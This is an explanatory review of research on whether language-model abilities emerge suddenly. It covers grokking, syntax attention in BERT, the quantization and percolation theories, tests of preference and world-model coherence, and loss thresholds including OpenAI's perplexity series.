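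In all three copies, loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The grammatical attention pattern appeared abruptly at the start of this fall. It then levelled off while loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to climb. The changes were still abrupt when the team used continuous metrics, and when they plotted the results against the size of the network's parameters instead of training steps. This makes it much less likely that the changes were the kind of measurement artefact Schaeffer and colleagues described.

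Chen's team compared this order with BIG-bench's chess task, in which the model must find a move that gives checkmate. Only large models succeeded, but smaller models had been getting steadily better at proposing legal moves. In both cases, measuring a prerequisite would have revealed progress that the final test did not show.

To test whether grammatical ability required the attention pattern, the researchers added a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded attention to grammatical neighbours. The table gives average results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model.

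| Treatment of grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Punished throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Punished for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalizing the pattern throughout training prevented the usual jump in BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues concluded that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. But accuracy still reached 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and they acknowledged that the model eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discourages attention to words the model needs, which could harm its grammar whether the pattern would have formed suddenly or gradually.

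Rewarding the pattern increased grammatical attention but did not improve BLiMP accuracy, and it made the model worse at predicting words and at GLUE. These results are a warning for anyone who wants to build structure first. Briefly penalizing the pattern early in training helped slightly, apparently because it let the model learn another useful strategy, but the advantage faded with longer training. Across random seeds, models with more of the pattern were not more capable.

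### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered a theory of how sudden gains in small skills could produce a smooth loss curve. They proposed that a network learns a very large number of separate skills or facts, which they called *quanta*. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and the frequencies follow a power law, with the kth quantum useful in a fraction of cases proportional to

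k^(−(α+1))

Here α is a positive constant. After the network has learned n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the rarer quanta it hasn't learned. The sum of their frequencies is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The network learns each quantum suddenly, but each new one reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the overall curve looks smooth.

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many quanta, and its avoidable loss falls by a factor of 10^α. If a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, a skill that is useful half as often needs twice as much training data. In this theory, each skill has a real threshold, but the network as a whole does not change abruptly when it crosses one.

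Michaud's team demonstrated the mechanism on 500 artificial tasks. In each, a network saw a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to say whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. Task frequencies followed a power law, so some tasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. These drops came at different times, and the total loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to have separate skills with these frequencies, so it doesn't show whether ordinary text has the same structure.

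They looked for signs of it in Pythia, a family of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary). Across the six smaller models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced loss by about 17%. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they left it out of the calculation. For some tokens, loss dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes.

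The theory can accommodate this if most predictions draw on several quanta, which is plausible because predicting a word in a physics conversation takes grammar, facts and a sense of who is speaking. But this assumption makes the theory hard to test, because a smooth curve could come from dozens of hidden jumps or from none.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model. With some common training methods, the time this model takes to reach the nth skill is proportional to n, so rare skills do not take disproportionately long. The Domino model seems to fit published results on training speed better, but it makes a clearly wrong prediction in another case.

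### When separate pieces connect

In the quantization model, each skill has its own threshold. A threshold can also come from many pieces joining together. Physicists study this as *percolation*, for example how many holes a material needs before water can flow through it. In 2024, Lubana and colleagues proposed a percolation model of emergence, in which an ability appears when the links a network has learned connect.

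A standard result about random networks shows why this can happen suddenly. Take a very large number of items and link random pairs of them, so that each item has c links on average. The share S of items in the largest connected group then satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

Up to one link per item, the only solution is zero. Beyond that point, one group quickly absorbs much of the network.

| Average links per item | Items in the largest group | Pairs of items it connects |
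|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically none | practically none |
| 1 | practically none | practically none |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

When a task requires getting from one item to another through known links, raising the average number of links per item from zero to one half connects almost no pairs of items, while raising it from one to two connects 63% of all pairs. This is a true threshold effect, with the threshold at an average of one link per item. Of these theories, this one is closest to the idea that useful abilities appear once a model's knowledge is connected. Applying it to a commercial model would require defining the items and links and counting them.

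*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses percolation differently, to describe the structure of the training data. Under some conditions, the data consists of separate subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, a pattern that Michaud and colleagues had to assume. However, the analysis suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time. If so, learning can be gradual even when the data consists of separate subtasks.

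### The same recipe with a different random start

Comparisons across model sizes are also weak because researchers often train only one model of each size. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that training runs that differ only in random seed can split into successes and failures. When they do, the result of a single run or an average over runs is misleading.

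Suppose a successful training run scores 90 on some task and a failed run scores 20. Across five model sizes, from smallest to largest, the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises in even steps from 27 to 83, which looks like steady improvement, although every run scores either 20 or 90. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing every model up to some size fail and every larger one succeed. That would look like a sharp threshold even though the chance of success rises gradually with size, and repeating the experiment could easily put the threshold at a different size.

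Michaud's team saw a milder version of this. Their results varied more with model size than with the amount of data, and they suggested that the random starting state may influence which skills a network learns. But in Chen's BERT models, the grammatical attention pattern appeared in the same short window for all three seeds. The only way to find out how much the seed matters in a given case is to train several copies, which is expensive for a large model.

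### A claimed phase transition in a small model

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state, such as ice melting. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claimed to have found one in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write character by character from a small collection of Shakespeare's text. They generated text from the model throughout training and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the collection.

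Around epochs 230–250, several statistics changed together in all five runs. The average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". The training loss did not change abruptly during this period.

Hong and Hong's main evidence is the *index of dispersion*, the variance of a count divided by its mean. They divided the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. The index is close to 1 for rare, independent events. As training progressed, it fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. They interpreted this swap as a sign that the model had reorganised how it produces words.

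The swap would happen even without any reorganisation. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the mean gives an index of 1 − p for correct words, and the same calculation gives p for incorrect ones. As the share of correct words rises from 10% to 90%, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Steady improvement in spelling is therefore enough to produce the main pattern, but it does not explain everything the paper reports, such as a peak in another statistic at the same time.

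The way the model generated text may also have sharpened the change. Hong and Hong say they used continuous measures to avoid the problem Schaeffer and colleagues identified, but they calculated those measures from all-or-nothing events. Their default setting always chose the most probable next character, so a small change in probability could switch the output from one fragment to another. A word counted as correct only if every character was right.

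The agreement between five runs strengthens the result, and the model may well have learned to form words fairly quickly. But Hong and Hong tested one architecture on one dataset and did not look inside the network. They list the connection to its internal workings as an open question. Their results are much weaker evidence of an internal transition than the work on induction heads or BERT, in which researchers identified a structure and changed the outcome by interfering with it.

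### From small networks to frontier models

Grokking is probably the hardest of these results to apply to a frontier model. Nanda's network went through fewer than 4,000 examples 40,000 times, so it could easily memorise them. Developers pretrain large language models on vast amounts of varied text, where memorising everything is a much less effective strategy. Something similar could still happen with a topic that has few examples, or in later training that repeats a small set of tasks. Even then, the change would affect one narrow skill and might barely alter the model's overall loss.

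Induction heads are a better candidate, because Olsson and colleagues saw them form in every model they examined that had more than one layer. Nanda and colleagues also cite evidence of fast learning in a large system outside language. In a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, the system acquired many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and learned opening theory on its own between 25,000 and 60,000. That is quick, but the number of training steps triples over the first of these periods, which leaves room for a good deal of gradual learning.

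A frontier model also learns far more skills than any of these networks. For the whole model to improve suddenly, many of those skills would have to depend on the same missing piece. Induction heads come close to being such a piece because so much text involves repetition, and the effect of their formation is large enough to see in the total loss. A laboratory that expects another such change late in training would need to propose what the missing piece is, and preferably show by experiment that the abilities don't appear without it.

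Research from 2026 has not closed the gap between small networks and large training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers have still demonstrated progress measures most completely in grokking, and that they typically derive these measures from the finished network before applying them to earlier copies. A developer could use that method to explain a jump after training has ended, but would need a measure that works on an unfinished model to predict one.

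## What could "internal coherence" mean, and does ability wait for it?

The strong form of the threshold claim is that coherence drives a sudden gain in ability. Testing this requires a way to measure coherence, and researchers have several. They have measured whether a model's choices fit a single ranking, whether it repeats the same mistakes, and whether its outputs match one consistent picture of a domain. They have also looked inside networks for orderly representations and for a shared store of information. One measure can improve while another gets worse, so a developer who claims a gain in coherence has to say which one improved.

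### Preferences that fit a single ranking

In decision theory, preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. An observer can then give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

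Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models against this standard. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The team asked every question in both orders, because models sometimes pick the same letter whatever it stands for. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μx and a variance σx², chosen to make this formula match the model's choices as closely as possible:

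P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of zero between the two averages gives a probability of 50%, a gap as large as the denominator gives 84%, and a gap twice as large as the denominator gives 98%.

If utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predict the rest, its preferences are close to a single ranking. These predictions became steadily more accurate with scale. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triads in the largest models. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triads, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

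So on this measure, coherence rises with scale. But the team compared finished models, mostly by plotting coherence against MMLU scores, and that can't show whether coherence or ability came first. Ability could well be the cause, since a model that misreads fewer questions will contradict itself less often.

Later studies have tested how much of the ranking comes from the forced choice. In Mazeika's results, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o valued lives equally regardless of nationality when the scale had a neutral midpoint, and ranked the countries only when it didn't. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra options of "equal preference" and "depends". When stating their preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of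 the time. A forced choice can still detect weak tendencies, but a tidy ranking of them does not show that a model has firm values.

### Small improvements and inconsistent choices

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether a model's ranking survives small changes to the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers turned 100 of Mazeika's outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from worst to best, and compared each version with the same 30 alternatives. A model passes a comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never falls as the outcome improves. The table shows the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

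| Version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size, but Mini beat the larger Standard model in both conditions. The test is strict because a single small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. It can also be too generous. A model that ignores the improvements altogether would pass because its rate would never fall. Ajayi and her co-authors added measures of the overall trend to help interpret the failures. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that coherent preferences simply come with scale.

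If a model's contradictory choices are just noise around a single ranking, and every outcome is equally noisy, its choices should obey *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this rule, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, broke this rule on moral dilemmas even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

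That result rules out equal noise, but not every kind of single ranking. Mazeika's formula lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If the model ranks A highest on average but its utility for A varies a lot, it may pick A over C only slightly more than half the time, even if it almost always picks B, whose utility varies less, over C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) includes a looser test, which requires only that a single ranking always place the option the model picks more often above the other. A ranking of this kind described most models' choices better than a mixture of several rankings did. But no model passed on all 12 sets of moral dilemmas, and the results depended on how severe the dilemmas were and the order of presentation.

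Even stable preferences may have little to do with ability. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models and predicted held-back choices with 94.4% accuracy. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. A panel of language models judged the work without being told the promised outcome.

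The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written when the prompt urged a strong effort won 76.8% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that coherent preferences motivate a model to do better work, but it doesn't rule out a link in other settings. Mazeika's team found that their largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, though choosing an option is quite a different test from writing a good essay.

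### Mistakes that repeat

A model can also be coherent in how it fails. If it makes the same mistake every time, the mistake is easy to predict and perhaps to correct. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these errors from scattered ones by asking each model the same question many times. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. In the hypothetical example below, the correct answer is 100 and each model gives two answers equally often.

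| Model | Its two answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong | 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Right only on average | 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Small | 106 and 114 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 14% |
| Large | 100 and 106 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

The large model has less bias and variance than the small one and a much smaller error, but its error-incoherence is higher because bias has fallen faster than variance. A rise in this measure therefore means that variance accounts for a larger share of the remaining error, not that the model has become more erratic overall.

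Hägele's team usually took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the calculation suited to probabilities, and for programming, they scored each attempt by which automated checks it passed. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models.

The clearest pattern was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Some of this reflects difficulty, because harder questions take longer. But the pattern remained when the team compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though the two groups had similar accuracy.

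This seems to conflict with Ajayi's finding that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. But Ajayi compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while Hägele's strongest result comes from comparing attempts that happened to run long with shorter ones. The model may already have been struggling in the long attempts. When Hägele's team instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

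The team sorted MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes. Larger models performed better at every level of difficulty, and performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. Larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. By this measure, models got better at hard questions without their errors becoming more coherent.

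A controlled experiment gave a similar result. The team trained transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long series of steps.

Researchers can also reduce variance directly by averaging several answers. Hägele and colleagues found that o4-mini's variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while its bias stayed the same. In the hypothetical example, averaging four independent answers would cut the large model's variance from 9 to 2.25 and its error from 18 to 11.25. The small model's error would fall only from 116 to 104. Coherence therefore affects performance here, but gradually and almost by definition, because variance is part of the error.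 Averaging works poorly for an agent that cannot undo its actions and try again.

### Good directions from an impossible map

A model that predicts well may still lack a consistent picture of its subject. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with transformers trained on sequences of taxi turns in Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, the best model produced a legal next turn 99% of the time. The team then drew the street map implied by its routes, matching moves to real streets wherever possible. The map still included streets running in physically impossible directions.

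Occasional mistakes in copying a correct map could have produced the same tangle, so the researchers added random errors to correct routes until they went wrong as often as the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. The model also navigated much worse when it had to make detours. It could therefore be almost perfectly accurate on ordinary routes while behaving in ways that were inconsistent with any possible map of Manhattan.

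In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues used another test, the *inductive bias probe*. They gave a trained model a small amount of new information and observed how it extrapolated. A model trained on the orbits of planets predicted orbits well, but its extrapolations did not reflect the forces between bodies, as they should have if it had learned Newtonian mechanics. A model trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves. Among the models tested, those with better probe scores also tended to perform better on new tasks that depended on the same underlying structure.

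This definition of coherence is probably the closest to Sutskever's idea of a gifted student, because it concerns what a model can do with unfamiliar problems. The correlation between probe scores and later performance gives his view some support, but a better dataset or a larger training run could have improved both.

### Looking for the map inside the model

Later work has complicated the taxi result. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined one of these models, trained on random walks through Manhattan, and found an accurate map inside it. From the network's internal activity alone, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. For intersections they had left out of the fitting, they could also predict which intersection a legal move would lead to in 89.2% of cases.

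The researchers tested whether the model used this map by editing its internal record of the taxi's position. When they changed the record to another intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from there. The model had a separate internal compass pointing towards the destination. Without the compass, it still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

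Beckmann attributes the impossible streets mainly to the model losing track of its position, even though its map is good. The network stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its internal activity. On long, unusual journeys, the signal for the current position weakens, and another intersection's pattern can become stronger. The model may then make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout the tests, the share of ordinary test routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on routes with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

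One of Vafa's measures tests whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection as interchangeable, as it should if it tracks position correctly. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of such routes. In all of them, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's internal position was correct where the routes met. The model failed later, on difficult continuations. An outsider judging only by the routes would have wrongly concluded that the model had tracked the positions incorrectly.

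Beckmann's team also compared two models of the same size, one trained on random walks and the other on shortest routes with some noise added. The team could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections in the first model and only 17.1% in the second. The first succeeded on 63.1% of forced detours, and the second on 0.2%. Varied training routes mattered far more than size. A much narrower model trained on random walks had an equally readable map and succeeded on 77.5% of detours, more than the larger random-walk model.

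If ability depended on crossing a coherence threshold, coherence would come first in training, and Beckmann and colleagues followed one run closely enough to check. The model learned which moves were legal and roughly where the destination lay before it could reliably tell intersections apart, so some useful abilities arrived before the precise map. Performance on difficult routes rose together with the model's ability to locate itself, and the accuracy of localisation followed a smooth S-shaped curve.

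### Orderly and tangled representations

Two networks can also produce the same output from very different internal structures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) disputes the common assumption that representations improve as models grow. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*, in which the network splits what should be one piece of information into disconnected parts (fracture) and behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other (entanglement).

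Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face in different ways, and the picture alone wouldn't show which network drew it. An orderly network might compute one eye and mirror it, so a single adjustment would change both. A fractured network might draw each eye separately, so adjusting one would leave the other unchanged. If its representation is also entangled, that adjustment might distort the mouth too.

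Kumar's team compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the team used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to train others to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks had much more orderly internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data and still respond differently when someone changes part of the system.

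These networks show that a model does not need orderly representations to perform its training task. Any advantage of order would have to appear elsewhere, such as in learning something new or combining ideas, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that tangled representations hold large models back there. But they did not compare language models, so their work provides no evidence about how a language model's representations change with scale, or whether that change has a threshold.

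### A shared workspace

A fifth meaning of coherence is that different processes in a model can use the same information. In neuroscience, *global workspace* theory holds that most processing in the brain is automatic and separate, while a small amount of information becomes widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that language models have developed something that works similarly.

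Gurnee's team introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens estimates how a model's internal activity affects its later output, averaged over many contexts. This shows which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it mentions them. The team calls the resulting set of representations the J-space, which lies within a band of the model's intermediate layers.

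The comparison with the brain concerns what the information does and does not settle whether a language model has experiences. The lens also averages across contexts, so it may miss a representation that has a strong effect in a few contexts but little effect overall.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its research, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the work. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers and that the report changed partly in response. This is more scrutiny than an ordinary company announcement gets, but it is not an independent replication.

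A workspace also differs from the other kinds of coherence because information can be available throughout a model and still be wrong or support contradictory answers. A stronger workspace might help a model combine information, but finding a workspace in a trained model does not show that reasoning appeared when the workspace passed some critical level.

### What a coherence threshold would require

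To show that ability waits for coherence, a developer would need evidence that coherence changed first and ability rose afterwards. The developer would also need to change coherence on purpose and show that ability changed as a result, because a third factor, such as more compute, could have raised coherence early and ability later. To show that there is a threshold, the developer would also need evidence that the gain in ability was concentrated around a particular level of coherence.

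| Study | Coherence changes first | Ability rises afterwards | Changing coherence moves ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | No test | No test of timing; both are higher in larger finished models | No test |
| Ajayi and colleagues | No test | No test | No test; reasoning raises coherence |
| Zhou and Ackerman | No test | No test | Indirect; preferred outcomes do not improve the work |
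| Hägele and colleagues | No test | No test of timing; accuracy on hard questions rises without more coherent errors | Yes, gradually, by averaging answers |
| Vafa and colleagues (2024) | No test | No test; accurate turns coexist with an impossible map | No test |
| Vafa and colleagues (2025) | No test | Correlation only, on new tasks | No test |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Tested in one run; legal moves come before the precise map | Navigation and localisation improve together | Yes, by strengthening the position signal |
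| Kumar and colleagues | No test; the networks are already trained | No test | No test of a gain in ability |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Main claim concerns trained models | Main claim concerns trained models | The lens estimates effects on output, not gains in ability |

Beckmann's taxi model comes closest to a full test, and it gives little support to the idea of a threshold. Some abilities appeared before the precise map, and others improved alongside it. Strengthening the position signal improved navigation, but it did so by helping the model use a map it already had, not by making an incoherent map coherent. A sharper test would strengthen the signal in small steps to see whether performance jumps at a particular level.

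The grokking experiments offer better evidence of a hidden change that precedes a gain in ability, but the researchers measured progress towards one arithmetic method, not coherence in general. Nobody has shown that any of the broader measures detects such a change in a large language model.

Such an experiment looks feasible. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews evidence that departures from rational choice respond to intervention, including a study in which training dramatically improved models' use of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability from new evidence. Ajayi and her co-authors propose using their ladders as a training signal for more coherent preferences. A developer could train several copies of a model to different levels of consistency, using the same compute for each, and test them on tasks that the extra training did not cover. If ability appears only once a model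 is coherent enough, performance on those tasks should stay low across the less consistent copies and then rise steeply between two neighbouring levels.

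## Do abilities appear at particular levels of prediction error?

Loss is a better candidate than coherence for the quantity that sets the threshold for an ability, because developers already measure it throughout pretraining. In a controlled 2024 study, performance on some hard tests began to rise at one particular loss, regardless of the model's size. OpenAI has since linked several of its models' abilities to levels of loss, but with much weaker controls.

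### One curve for models of different sizes

Parameter count and training compute are imperfect measures of how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, can score higher on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 despite using less compute, because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares models by pretraining loss.

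The researchers trained more than 30 transformers on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same architecture. They trained the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets.

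On each dataset, the points for all three models fell on one curve, so models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. This suggests that size helped only by lowering loss. The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, and their results largely fell on shared curves too.

On eight of the datasets, which included trivia and reading comprehension, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues summarise the pattern like this:

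performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and the scale puts random guessing at zero. The function f rises as loss falls. With the amount of training text fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model, and N₀ and α are constants. A threshold in loss then implies a threshold in size:

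N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This could explain the jumps across model sizes that Wei and colleagues collected. It could also explain why those jumps came at different sizes in different model families, since better data or longer training can bring a smaller model to the same loss.

Three details narrow this finding. Scores rose gradually as loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends rather than jumps. The four tests that share the threshold are two kinds of test, each in two languages. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four tests, so the evidence that different models start to improve at the same loss comes from only three models.

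Du's team checked the single-curve result on LLaMA models of four sizes, reading the values off Meta's published graphs. Most points again fell on one curve, and the exceptions were some early points for the largest model. But the graphs covered question answering and commonsense reasoning, not the four tests that showed a threshold.

### The bend under graded metrics

Du and colleagues also tested whether the bend came from all-or-nothing scoring. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the improvement still began at the threshold. The Brier score started improving earlier, but this doesn't support the mirage argument once the scores are compared with what a model that knows nothing would get.

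The paper's version of the score adds up the squared gaps for all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong. If each option is correct equally often, its average is 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, yet the second has half the error of the first. A score therefore shows progress on the task only if it is below 0.75, and the models did not score below 0.75 until their loss fell below the threshold.

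Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results, where jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer's team switched to the Brier score. On those four tasks, they found that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline. They had to infer how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores, so their finding isn't conclusive, but it weakens one of the better pieces of evidence for the mirage account.

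Performance can still be changing when the average is flat. Wu and Lo found opposite trends on easy and hard MMLU questions, which could cancel out in Du's average as well. On the word problems, a model gets credit only if its final answer is right, and Du's team did not report a graded metric, so the scores could have missed early progress.

### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI has made a similar argument about its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The post appeared on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, but his claim about abilities can be judged separately.

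Pachocki describes a pretrained model as a compressor. A program can store text by using few bits for tokens to which the model assigns a high probability and many for those to which it assigns a low one, so better predictions make smaller files. In his account, pretraining creates a model's capabilities, and later methods such as prompting and reinforcement learning bring them out.

According to Hindustan Times, the evaluation data is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. GPT-4, at about 0.91, was good at using chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Pachocki reports "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics at log-perplexities below 0.8.

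Pachocki's most detailed example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models problems that mathematicians have not solved for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a prediction error of about 0.76, solutions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks research on deep learning could change just as suddenly, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

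The loss curve also steepened sharply in 2026. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automated research. If loss falls faster, abilities that depend on it will appear closer together in time, even if none of them has a threshold.

Pachocki acknowledges four limitations of the measure. Developers use different training and evaluation data, and perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task. It also misses gains made outside pretraining, such as those from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of what people write is impossible to predict.

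### What a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means

OpenAI uses "log-perplexity" to mean cross-entropy loss, which developers normally calculate with natural logarithms. If OpenAI did so here, GPT-4 has a perplexity of e^0.91, or 2.48, and the later model has one of e^0.76, or 2.14. The table also shows the geometric average probability that each model gives the correct next token, and how much more probable it makes a typical 100-token passage than GPT-4 does.

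| Level and what OpenAI links to it | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token | 100-token passage, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 1/3,000 |
| GPT-4, useful chain-of-thought | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 1 |
| Gains in cybersecurity and mathematics (below this level) | 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% | 60,000 |
| Open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 3.3 million |
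| Start of the forecast window | 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | 1.3 billion |
| End of the forecast window | 0.68 | 1.97 | 51% | 10 billion |

The figure of 3.3 million comes from reducing the prediction error by 0.15 on each of 100 tokens, since e^(100 × 0.15) = e^15. The model with an error of 0.76 still gives the exact passage a probability of only about one in 10³³. The same improvement would make a compressed file about 16% smaller. If OpenAI had used base-2 logarithms, the passage would be only about 33,000 times more probable.

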